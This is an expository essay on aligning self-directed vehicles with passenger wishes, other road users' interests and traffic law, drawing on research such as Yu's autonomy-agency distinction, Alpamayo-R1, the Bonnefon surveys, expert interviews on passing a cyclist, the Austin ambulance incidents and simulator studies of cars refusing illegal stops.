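# Aligning self-directed vehicles with passenger wishes, human values and traffic law

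## What a self-directed vehicle is and where its goals come from

A self-directed vehicle drives itself and also interprets or forms goals and adapts them. The research literature calls it an "agentic vehicle". In an ordinary driverless car, an automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver) accepts a destination and goes there. A self-directed vehicle may also have to work out what a passenger means by "hurry", record that this passenger dislikes hard braking, or change the destination because the passenger has fallen ill. Aligning such a vehicle means keeping its goals in line with the wishes of its passengers, the interests of the people around it and traffic law. These sometimes conflict, usually in small, everyday ways.

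Suppose a passenger is late for work and the car comes up behind a slow cyclist. The road has a solid centre line, which some countries let drivers cross to pass a very slow cyclist, but this one does not. The car can wait, which makes the passenger later still. It can squeeze past within the lane, which respects the line but leaves the cyclist less room. Or it can cross the line, which gives the cyclist room and saves the passenger a few minutes, but breaks the law and puts oncoming traffic at risk. Probably nobody gets hurt in any of these cases. But a car in city traffic could face some version of this choice every day, and its software will do one of the three things whether or not anybody decided which. Researchers can ask people about the choice in a survey, or express it as a function for a computer to minimise. Either way, it helps to know first what kind of machine is choosing and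 which part of it holds the preference.

### Autonomy and agency

The usual scale for driverless cars, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), has six levels, starting at 0 for no automation. It measures how much of the driving the car does without a human, but not how the car interprets what a passenger says, such as "I'm late".

Jiangbo Yu, a transport engineer at McGill University, proposed a separate measure for that in *From Autonomy to Agency*, first posted in July 2025. Yu (2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to operate by internal rules without external control, and agency as the capacity to start an action from an internal representation of goals, values or purposes, often in negotiation with others. A revised version of the paper treats the two as independent dimensions, so a vehicle can have much of one and little of the other. A shuttle that runs a fixed loop perfectly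 and takes no requests has autonomy but hardly any agency. A human-driven car with an assistant that replans the day's errands is the reverse. In the cyclist case, autonomy is the ability to carry out any of the three manoeuvres without a driver, while agency lets the passenger's lateness affect which one the car carries out.

The revised paper also grades agency from level 0 to level 4, offering the scale as one possible classification, not an industry standard like the SAE levels. Yu's examples can be ordered by how much of the goal the vehicle sets itself, though this order may not match the numbered levels. The first is the conventional driverless car, which executes a fixed task with preset responses. Next is a car that discusses a delay with its passengers, followed by one that learns a user's preferences about accessibility or privacy and changes its routes to suit. Another changes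 its destination to a hospital when a passenger has a heart attack and, if the passenger cannot answer, alerts the emergency services without asking. The last is a car that detects a fault, refuses to give a ride and drives itself to a repair shop, though Yu adds that it does so with its owner's permission.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) characterizes agency by four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It profiles several systems on these properties, including a Waymo car. Yu instead treats autonomy as separate from agency. A robotaxi that cannot reinterpret a request therefore has little agency by Yu's measure, but its independence counts towards agency on the four-part account. Yu's division suits the cyclist case better because it isolates the step at which a passenger's wish becomes a goal. The four-part account is still a useful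 corrective, since even a car that never converses with anyone has some policy towards cyclists.

### What vehicles on the road can do today

Yu presents the agentic vehicle as a concept rather than a product about to go on sale, and the commercial record supports this. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries riders without a driver in 14 cities, and by August 2026 its cars had covered more than 200 million driverless miles. These cars are highly autonomous, but the conversational assistant in the newest one, the Ojai, does not drive it. The assistant is Google's Gemini, and Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes it as entirely independent of the driving system. It can set the air conditioning or find a coffee shop. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), a rider can ask it to have the car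 pull over, but otherwise it controls neither movement nor routing, and it has no access to live driving data. If a rider mentions a meeting at nine, the assistant will reply, but the car will not change how it drives behind the cyclist.

Tesla, by contrast, is moving towards joining the two systems. Its cars carry Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and drivers can already use it to add a stop or change the route by voice, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026). Spoken control of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software, was still in development in July 2026. When an owner asked to be able to name the lane or driveway the car should take, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied "Working on it". Musk had said in June that the feature was about three months away, but Tesla had announced no release date. In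 the meantime, owners could sometimes get a different turn at a junction by switching on the indicator early. The commands under discussion concern where to turn and park, not how boldly to drive.

Vehicles now on sale or for hire have far more autonomy than agency. The richer abilities associated with agency exist mainly in research systems, and understanding what they add requires looking at how the software chooses.

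### How the software picks a manoeuvre

The older design splits the work into modules. One module finds the cyclist, the line and the oncoming traffic in the sensor data. Another predicts where everyone will be over the next few seconds. A planner then generates candidate paths and rejects any that break a hard constraint, which is a limit that no benefit can override. It scores each remaining path with a weighted cost, which is the sum of risk, delay, discomfort and rule-breaking after each is multiplied by a weight. It then picks the path with the lowest total. The planner will therefore reject any path across the solid line if the engineers made the line a hard constraint, but if they made crossing a cost, enough delay can outweigh it.

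A vision-language-action model uses one neural network to turn camera images and words into driving actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes one in detail. Its inputs are camera images, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a user's command. The model first writes a short explanation that links what is in the scene to a decision. Then a component called the action expert refines random noise, step by step, into values for acceleration and curvature. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes this as the last stage before a path. The path has 64 points a tenth of a second apart, so it reaches a little over six seconds ahead.

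Such a model learns from examples, not from a written penalty for crossing a solid line. NVIDIA's annotators labelled those examples from a closed list of driving decisions, which includes all three options in the cyclist case. "Lead obstacle following" means keeping a safe gap to whatever is in front. An "in-lane nudge" is a temporary shift sideways without crossing a line. An "out-of-lane nudge" is a brief, intentional crossing of the lane line to gain clearance around a blockage or hazard. The list does not rank these options. Annotators use a separate list of features to record whether the line is dashed or solid, when they think this influenced the decision.

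The two designs also leave different records of their decisions. A modular planner can show the paths it rejected and how it scored each one. Alpamayo generates a single path by default, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), so an engineer who asks why the car crossed the line gets a written explanation but no scored alternatives. The explanation is not fully reliable. NVIDIA's researchers warn that training by imitation alone can produce explanations that don't match the car's motion, so they added a reward of 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. They report a 37% gain in consistency from the training stage that included this reward.

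Commercial systems mix the designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for a few large models instead of many small modules, but against a single network that nobody can inspect. Waymo's learned driver proposes a path, and a separate onboard layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws. A slower vision-language model supplies hints about unusual scenes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The hint prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

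### Where the goals reside

A "goal" in all this implies no inner wish. It is whatever the software's computation favours, and several different things shape that.

Recorded human driving is the earliest source of a self-directed vehicle's goals. NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of it from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. A network that learns by imitation picks up how those drivers treated cyclists, including their bad habits. NVIDIA's annotators remove clips of illegal or unsafe driving, but hand-checked data make up only about a tenth of the labelled set. Waymo also relied heavily on human driving in earlier years. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage, so its cars increasingly learn from their own recorded driving.

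A vehicle's goals also come from its training reward. After imitation, developers often train a driving model further by scoring its output, a stage known as post-training. In Alpamayo-R1, the score for the path has three terms: squared distance from an expert driver's path, a collision term, and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Traffic law has no term of its own and affects training indirectly, through what the expert did and through a separate grade for the model's written explanation. If the expert in a clip crossed a solid line to pass a cyclist, the distance term would penalize a model that stayed behind. Waymo's rewards come from simulation, with the help of an automated evaluator called the Critic. Waymo tunes the Critic to detect faults ranging from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, so whoever decides what counts as a fault is setting goals for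 the car.

Goals are easier to read in the planner's cost function and limits, and in any checking layer such as Waymo's, because engineers write at least some of them down. User settings are cruder. Many cars offer a few preset modes such as "sport", "comfort" or "eco". A spoken request can convey more if the assistant is connected to the driving software. A less obvious source of goals is the system prompt in Alpamayo's text input, a standing instruction that defines the model's role before any user says anything. Operators also employ remote staff, who can advise a car that has stopped and has no acceptable way forward. A fleet update can change nearly all of these sources overnight.

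### Three timescales of change

Goal adaptation is any change in what the vehicle pursues, and it happens at very different speeds. The quickest kind lasts for one trip. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, built a research system that responds to remarks like "I'm late for work". During training it maximises a reward with three parts:

R = w_s · R_safety + w_e · R_efficiency + w_c · R_comfort

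A large language model reads the passenger's remark together with a description of the scene and proposes the weights w. An aggressive style gets a larger weight on efficiency and a higher preferred speed. The safety part adds to the sum only if the time to collision (how long until impact if nobody changes course) stays above a threshold, which also varies with the instruction. So the passenger's hurry changes the value of time and can also change what counts as safe enough. The sum has no separate term for traffic law. Wang and colleagues tested driving only in simulation, where they report that the system adapted to instructions while staying safe.

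Change across one user's history is slower and less visible. The same system learns a driver's long-term style. Thirty people drove twenty scenarios in a simulator with a wheel and pedals, and the researchers compressed each person's profile into a string of numbers that conditions the driving. In their user studies, people could recognise the result as a particular driver's style. Someone who habitually passes cyclists too close would presumably get a car that tends to do the same, without having asked for it. Tesla's released features are much more limited. Its summer 2026 update extends automatic navigation to places the user often visits, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新，Grok拓展车控能力、导航记忆偏好路线等* (2026). Musk has also promised that its cars will remember where and how an owner likes to park.

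The third timescale is that of updates to the whole fleet. At Waymo, the Critic flags poor driving in the logs, engineers' tools generate better alternatives, the driving software trains on them, and the new version is released after it passes simulation and a safety review. Such an update affects every car and every cyclist those cars meet, but it is at least deliberate and reviewed, unlike a habit that builds up from a single user's trips. Yu lists goal drift among the risks of agentic vehicles. Here, the term means goal adaptation that moves conduct away from the intended rules without a decision by anyone with authority.

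### Who has a stake

Six parties have a stake in what the car does behind the cyclist. The passenger wants to arrive. The owner, who may be the passenger, a parent or a leasing firm, wants to avoid damage and fines. The operator, the company responsible for running a driverless fleet day to day, cares about complaints and journey times as well as crashes. The manufacturer chose the training data and the rewards, and needs one design to suit many owners and cities. Other road users, here the cyclist and anyone in the oncoming lane, bear much of the physical risk. The state painted the line and wants people to obey lines generally, even when crossing this one would do no harm.

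These roles combine in different ways. In a private car, the passenger and the owner are often the same person and there is no operator, whereas a robotaxi company may own the fleet, run it and have developed its driving software. Some parties also cannot state a wish during the trip. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a birthday party and woke when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door to ask if he was all right. He had given the car a destination but no further instructions, and people outside the car intervened in the trip. The cyclist has even less influence, because they cannot instruct the car while it is deciding whether to pass and depend on what the manufacturer, the operator and the state have already put into the software. Waymo does use feedback from communities as well as riders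 when it retrains its models, but only after the event.

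## Whose interests a vehicle should serve when they conflict

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario, presented to a group of experts, in which a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist. The passenger wants to get to the office on time, the cyclist wants a safe distance, and the road policymaker wants everyone to stay in their own lane. Waiting delays the passenger, squeezing past crowds the cyclist, and crossing the line goes against the policymaker's wish, and better sensors would not remove this conflict.

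The literature on AI alignment contains four recurring answers to the question of whose interests should prevail. Most of it is about chatbots and other assistants and mentions cars only in passing, so applying each answer to driving takes some work.

### The passenger's agent

The simplest answer is that whenever the car has options, it should take the one its passenger would choose. The passenger chose the trip and usually pays for it, and anyone who acts on another person's behalf, as a chauffeur does, should pursue that person's goals and not their own. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) calls this kind of fit between an AI system and its user "direct alignment", and calls a fit with the goals of society at large "social alignment".

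A close pass saves the passenger a few minutes, but it frightens the cyclist, who bears most of the risk without having agreed to it. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and direct alignment leaves them out.

For most of what a car does, it seems right that it should serve its passenger as far as the law allows. Human drivers pursue their own ends too, and society deals with the side effects through traffic law, fines and insurance. But *Aligned with Whom?* points out that existing norms can fail to control such effects, either because the people using an AI system may break them or because they may not cover a harm that the new technology makes possible. For example, thousands of identical cars that always pass cyclists with the legal minimum of space could make a road miserable to cycle on without breaking any rule, whereas one driver doing the same is only a nuisance.

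It is also unclear which of the passenger's wishes should count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's preferences shift with time and context. A late passenger may want the car to hurry, then be appalled by how it passes a cyclist. The car could instead serve the wishes the passenger would have with better information, such as how likely the pass is to injure someone. This works when people change their minds because they have learned something, but not when a passenger gets used to aggressive driving and comes to like it, since neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed. This is a practical problem for a car that adapts to its user over many trips, because its own driving may have produced the preference it is now serving.

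### Equal weight for everyone

Another answer is to count everyone the car affects, and to count them equally. The formal case for this comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose theorem of 1955 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out before criticising it. It assumes that each person's preferences are consistent enough for a single number, called utility, to represent how good any outcome is for them, and that the same is true of the AI system's preferences. It also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Finally, if every person prefers one prospect to another, the system must prefer it too. From these premises it follows that the system's utility is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

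U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁(x) is its value to the first person, and w₁ is a fixed weight. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone neutral about risk, not knowing which of these people they would turn out to be, would assume an equal chance of being each.

Suppose the car is behind the cyclist, and waiting lowers a late passenger's utility by 3 units while a close pass lowers the cyclist's by 5. With one passenger on board, the car waits. With two equally late passengers, waiting loses 6 units, so the car passes, although the close pass is just as bad for the cyclist. Some people will think this is correct, since two people's time matters more than one's. By the same reasoning, a full minibus should pass cyclists more closely than a car with one occupant, which would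 be hard to justify to a cyclist.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether anyone can put the 3 and the 5 on the same scale. Even one person may be unable to say how much fear is worth ten minutes, and comparing two people's losses is harder still. Defenders of equal weighting can answer that some comparisons are easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that one person's severe illness plainly outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. By the same reasoning, a broken leg outweighs a late arrival. The comparison is difficult when the cyclist is merely uncomfortable and the passenger merely delayed, as in most encounters.

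A better reply is that a moral standard is different from a method of deciding, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress. Someone can believe that everyone's interests count equally without wanting the car to add them up at every encounter. Over a year of driving, a fixed rule about how much room to leave might serve everyone's interests better than a fresh calculation each time, because the calculation would rest on guesses about strangers. This reply is consistent with counting everyone's interests equally, but the engineer still has to decide which rule to write.

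### The standards of a good driver

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. They also argue that an AI system with a particular job should meet the standards appropriate to that job. For example, they say cars should follow the rules of the road. Driving has well-developed standards, some in the traffic code and some in habits such as letting a bus pull out, so the car should do what a good driver does, whoever is inside it.

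One advantage is that the car only has to comply with a limited set of rules, without estimating what each stranger wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that much AI training already works this way, even though developers describe it as learning people's preferences. When a developer pays people to compare two outputs of a model, it usually asks which is more helpful or less harmful. The raters are then judging what makes a good assistant, which has little to do with their own wishes. Waymo's automated Critic does something similar when it grades the company's driving for faults.

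A self-directed vehicle complicates matters because it has two jobs. It is a driver, but once it discusses plans with its passenger it is also an assistant, and assistants are supposed to favour the person they help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put a limit on this: a good assistant promotes one person's interests while avoiding harm to others. On that view "I'm late" is a reason to look for a faster route or to message the office, but not to pass the cyclist more closely. (When the car should refuse a request outright is a further question.)

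Good drivers are an imperfect guide because they disagree, probably most of all when people's interests conflict. Suryana and colleagues note that the UN's reference models of a competent and careful driver cover situations such as another car cutting in, where everyone gains if the automated car avoids a crash. The models offer much less guidance on situations in which one person gains and another loses. Common practice is also unreliable. One expert they interviewed said that automated cars should follow the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them.

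Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that people can negotiate the standards, either for one system or for a whole class of systems. A regulator could, for instance, specify how much room a car must leave and how long it should wait before passing. This addresses the objection that the standards are vague, but the approach then depends on who takes part in the negotiation and what would make its result fair.

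### Terms that everyone could accept

The fourth answer starts from the fact that people hold different moral views and will continue to do so. A car imposes risks and delays on people who never chose it. Those people are owed a justification that makes sense from their point of view, and the car's owner or maker cannot provide one by pointing to their own values. So the car should follow principles that come out of a fair process. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, rather than discover which morality is true. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling later apply this to two popular targets for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved,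 and that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system to the people it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise looks to fair social deliberation for the principles that should settle claims between users and society.

How fair terms would treat the cyclist depends on how one understands fairness. A strict version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires standards that nobody could reasonably reject. One way to apply it is to compare complaints person by person without adding them up. A close pass would frighten the cyclist and carry some chance of serious injury, while each passenger would lose only a few minutes by waiting. The cyclist's complaint is stronger however many people are in the minibus, so this method avoids the awkward result of the equal-weight calculation. It may go too far the other way, since a long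 enough queue of delayed people surely ought to matter.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that when developers need people to judge how harmful an AI system's behaviour is, they could choose judges from those most exposed to the harm, partly because these people know more about it. For cars, cyclists could grade recorded overtaking manoeuvres.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three replies to the objection that people will never agree on whose interests a vehicle should serve. Drivers and cyclists, for example, have long argued about road space. First, designers can use terms that people would agree to if they bargained, without waiting for an actual bargain. Second, many choices, such as the cabin temperature, hardly affect outsiders, so outsiders don't need to agree to them. Third, agreeing on a few principles is easier than agreeing on how to weigh every person's preferences against everyone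 else's.

The last of these is persuasive, but the first is risky. A hypothetical agreement is always somebody's estimate, and for now the people estimating it mostly work for the company that wrote the software. Even so, fair terms and the good-driver standard fit together well, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine them. The car can follow a definite standard from minute to minute, and people outside the company can object to that standard if it is unfair. Within those limits, the passenger has a lot of say over the route, the stops and the smoothness of the ride.

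### What people approve of and what they would buy

A car that treats everyone fairly does little good if nobody will ride in it. The best-known evidence on this comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016). It reports six online surveys, with 1,928 US residents in total, about crashes in which the car must kill someone. Participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

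In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), the median respondent placed the most moral programming at 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

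In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with someone else, in some cases a family member. They still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. But their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they would buy themselves.

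Respondents also disliked the idea of a law that would bind everyone at once. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, although it was higher for cars than for human drivers. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of a safer technology. They also warned that people had given these opinions at the very start of a public debate and might change them.

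Later studies give the basic finding some support. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (2023) again found significant differences between how people thought cars should be designed and which cars they intended to buy. It suggests that people respond quickly and emotionally when they imagine their own sacrifice, but reason more slowly when asked about design.

The size of the conflict is less certain. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Frank and colleagues had people judge such dilemmas from different positions. People who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than people who took the pedestrian's, but most of this group still preferred to sacrifice the passenger. A 2017 commentary, also titled *The Social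 Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that incomplete scenarios and the wording of the purchase questions may have produced some of the conflict. It proposes asking people separately about cars for themselves and cars for others. Bonnefon and colleagues had already done something similar in their fourth survey, where they asked how comfortable people were with other cars having each program, and they still found a gap.

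These results reveal less about everyday driving than their fame suggests. The surveys presented outcomes as certain, as Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge, whereas almost everything is uncertain when a car is behind the cyclist. Protecting the passenger in the surveys also meant killing someone else, while waiting behind the cyclist is usually safe for both people and the passenger loses only time. Knowing that people do not want their car to kill them therefore tells us very little about how many minutes they would give up so that a cyclist can ride without fear. The much larger Moral Machine survey does not fill this gap, because it also asked about fatal crashes.

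People may similarly want other people's cars to be considerate and their own to be quick, but someone would have to test this with delays instead of deaths. Preferences may also differ for robotaxis, because riders don't buy the car and may not know how it treats cyclists.

### What experts said about the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues' interviews come much closer to ordinary driving. The team invited 35 specialists in automated vehicles, and 18 took part. Twelve came from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, traffic psychology and law.

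After some general questions, the experts watched a video of a commute. The passenger had an important meeting and would arrive on time, in 20 minutes, if the car kept its speed. The car came up behind a cyclist going half as fast, on a road with solid double yellow lines. There was no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane was empty. The researchers asked what would happen next and why. Many of the experts also said what the car ought to do, though the researchers had not directly asked, and the researchers kept these recommendations separate from the predictions.

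Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited traffic law and safety. Those who predicted that it would overtake gave more reasons, including punctuality, comfort and the frustration of drivers behind. Five of them expected the human in the car to lose patience and take over the driving. One expert thought overtaking would be legal in Britain if the cyclist was going slower than 10 miles an hour.

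The recommendations were more one-sided. Only one expert, the specialist in law, said the car *should* stay behind. Several said it should overtake even though this meant crossing the lines. They argued that a car crawling behind a bicycle holds up traffic and may provoke others to take risks. Some added that having a car follow closely for a long time is unpleasant for the cyclist, a drawback of waiting that the simple version of the problem leaves out.

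Suryana and colleagues identified thirteen categories of reasons across the interviews, including fairness, environmental responsibility, local custom and public acceptance. They report a rough order of priority. Safety came first, and the experts treated it as non-negotiable. Efficiency and comfort usually appeared alongside safety and did not override it. Compliance with the law mattered but often gave way when it clashed with other goals. The interviewers also asked the experts to rank the three parties and the three manoeuvres directly, but the 2025 paper leaves those answers for future work. The published order is therefore the researchers' interpretation of what the experts said, and nobody has yet reported how many favoured waiting, squeezing past or crossing the line.

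Experts who agree that safety comes first can still disagree about what it requires. One thought it was safer to stay behind the cyclist and avoid a risky manoeuvre, while another thought it was safer to overtake because a slow car disrupts traffic. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that the standards of a good driver will be enough, since even experts disagree about what those standards require.

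The study also has limitations. The researchers recruited only eighteen people, through their own networks and referrals, and none of them specifically represented cyclists. Many of the answers also assumed that a human could take the wheel, which isn't the case in a driverless taxi. The preference for crossing the line is best read as evidence that strict rule-following has real drawbacks, which may or may not justify breaking the law.

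### Public interest without a crash

Some experts raised concerns that went beyond the people at the scene. One mentioned emissions, and another worried that lanes reserved for automated cars would exclude people who cannot afford one. Such interests are easy to overlook because a car can harm them without hitting anyone. Route choice is a good example, since nobody is in danger and the arithmetic is simple.

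Suppose 1,000 cars drive into a city each morning and can take either of two routes. Route A always takes 60 minutes. The time on route B is proportional to the number of cars using it, so it takes 6 minutes with 100 cars and 60 with all 1,000. A car that serves only its own passenger will take B, because B is never slower than A and is faster unless every car is on it. If all 1,000 cars do this, every trip takes 60 minutes.

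Now split the cars evenly. The 500 on route A still take 60 minutes, but the 500 on route B take only 30, so the average falls to 45. No other split does better. If x is the share of cars on route B, the average time in minutes is

60(1 − x) + 60x²

and this is lowest when x is one half.

Nobody is worse off than before, and half the passengers save half an hour. Yet the arrangement is unstable, because a passenger on route A could save almost 30 minutes by switching to B. The switch would add only 3.6 seconds to each trip already on B, which none of those passengers would notice. Over 500 cars, though, the delay adds up to 30 minutes, about as much as the passenger who switched would save.

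The four answers differ in this case. A car that acts as its passenger's agent switches to B. A car that weighs everyone equally stays on A, because switching would produce no overall gain. The good-driver standard offers little help, because taking the quicker road breaks no rule and isn't rude. Under fair terms, it also matters whether the same people always get the slow road, which the average doesn't show. If the cars took turns, every passenger would average 45 minutes over time, and it is hard to see who could reasonably object.

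One company cannot easily bring this about alone. Suppose a fleet with a fifth of the cars sends all of them along route A while everybody else takes B. Route B then takes 48 minutes, and the average across all 1,000 cars drops to 50.4. But the fleet's own riders spend 60 minutes travelling, 12 more than its competitors' riders. This creates the same social dilemma even though no lives are at stake, because people might well approve of such a fleet but book with another one. A rule or a road charge that applied to everyone could remove the disadvantage. Real roads are more complicated, and some trips are more urgent than others, but the incentive is the same.

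### Driverless cars and ambulances in Austin

The public interest was more urgent in Austin, Texas, in the early hours of 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting at a bar. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). City officials gave a fuller account at a council committee meeting on 29 April.

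The Austin Chronicle reported from that meeting that the car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and the ambulance had to take another route. A police officer eventually got in and moved the car, which took a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). Meanwhile, firefighters who had set up a corridor for ambulances found four or five Waymo cars stopped at a junction with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

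Officials said the first blockage did not affect patient care or the overall response. The city was lucky, and a count of collisions would not include the episode.

Here the four answers agree. A good driver gets out of an ambulance's way, no fair terms would put a pickup ahead of it, and hardly any passenger would want their car to stay put. So the software in Austin probably failed to treat an officer's hand signals as a reason to move, rather than weighing the interests and favouring the wrong one. A police lieutenant told the meeting that automated vehicles had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023, and that they complied more with traffic signals than with officers. A good driver usually obeys the signal but makes an exception when an officer is directing traffic, and the cars did not reliably apply that exception.

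Both the operator's decisions and the cars' behaviour mattered. The city expects companies to keep their vehicles about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency, but an ambulance commander said the zone around the shooting was significantly smaller. Waymo did not attend the meeting, but said it had given officials a detailed, confidential account of the night and would improve its emergency procedures.

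Austin's records list 248 reported incidents of many kinds involving automated vehicles since 2023, though the city has not independently verified them. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or flashing lights. The agency told developers to concentrate on fixing this immediately and called them to meetings before the end of the month.

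## When a vehicle should refuse or overrule its passenger

A rider stuck behind a slow cyclist may repeatedly tell the car to go round. If the car follows the standards of a good driver, it will sometimes have to refuse. How far it should go in refusing or overruling the rider depends partly on how the rider makes the request, because who is in charge of the car's next action differs between a spoken remark, a menu setting and a press of the accelerator.

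Most requests are legal. A rider who wants a different route, a gentler ride or an earlier stop should normally get it, even if it is a poor choice. If a rider asks the car to break the law, such as by crossing a solid line, the software itself would commit the offence. With a setting that permits breaking the law, the decision comes earlier. The driver picks a fast profile once, and the software may then exceed the speed limit many times without asking again. In a physical override, the person steers, brakes or accelerates, and the car either yields or resists.

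These categories are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Obeying "Pull over here" is legal on one street and an offence on the next, and the passenger may not know whether stopping is allowed.

### What people do when the car objects

Stampf, Knuth and colleagues, in *Law and Order*, studied this kind of request at Ulm University in Germany. They began with an online survey of 49 drivers, who watched three videos of an automated car obeying the law even when this inconvenienced its user. In one, the car kept to 60 km/h while others overtook it. In another, it kept the required following distance and other drivers moved into the gap. In the third, it drove past a friend waiting in a no-stopping zone and parked 100 metres further on.

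Most respondents wanted a car that obeys the law, but many of the same people wanted to be able to overrule the car. In the parking video, 37 of the 49 said they would have behaved differently at the wheel, nearly all by stopping, but only 17 wanted the car to behave differently. The corresponding numbers were 32 and 10 for the speeding video, and 35 and 12 for the following-distance video. Yet in each case at least half of the respondents said they would want to take control, and about three-quarters said so about the waiting friend. Stampf and colleagues suggest that users want to keep the responsibility for breaking a rule.

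The team then put 30 people, aged 18 to 34, into a virtual-reality simulator. Each had to pick up a man standing in a no-stopping zone, with a free car park about 250 metres away. Using the car park meant waiting about a minute for him to walk there. In the automated drives, participants gave spoken commands, which a researcher behind the scenes carried out by pressing keys. Each person drove under five arrangements, once with other cars parked illegally nearby and once without, for a total of 60 drives per arrangement.

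| What the car did when the person wanted to stop | Drives ending in the no-stopping zone (of 60) | Mean perceived conflict (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (manual driving) | 52 | 1.80 |
| Gave a spoken warning (manual driving) | 47 | 3.24 |
| Offered to hand over the controls | 41 | 3.15 |
| Asked for confirmation, then stopped | 46 | 3.32 |
| Refused and drove to the car park | 0 | 3.29 |

The last row shows zero because the study's design gave those participants no way to force a stop. People felt more conflict whenever the car raised the law, even if they were driving and it only warned them. But a flat refusal produced no more conflict than a question did, and there was strong evidence that conflict did not differ among the four arrangements in which the car objected. Trust also did not differ among the three automated responses, and it was higher with a refusal (3.87 out of 5) than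 in manual driving (3.44).

Asking for confirmation therefore achieved little. It created as much conflict as refusing, and in 46 of 60 drives the car still stopped where it was not allowed to. Participants dropped their request only three times after the car queried it. Their comments were more mixed than the averages. Seven participants said being questioned or refused raised their trust, and four said it lowered it. One complained, "I can not stop even if I say it explicitly". The stakes were also only a minute's wait in a simulation, and people might resent a refusal much more if it made them miss a flight.

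If refusing is unattractive, perhaps the car could persuade its passenger instead. In *Examining Psychological Conflict-Handling Strategies for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) gave 36 people two minutes to reach a bakery and collect their mother's birthday cake, on a road with a 60 km/h limit. The navigation system predicted that they would arrive a minute after closing time. They could raise the car's speed with buttons or take over completely. Each person drove twelve times, once with no objection from the car and once with each of eleven messages. The messages included an explanation about fines, thanks, a joke about the weather and a threat ("I'll report you!").

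Every participant tried to speed in every drive, but five of the 432 drives stayed within the limit. Nine people took over driving when the car made a threat, compared with three when it made no objection. The threat also scored worst for acceptance. Polite and factual messages did no measurable harm to trust or acceptance, but they did not slow anyone down.

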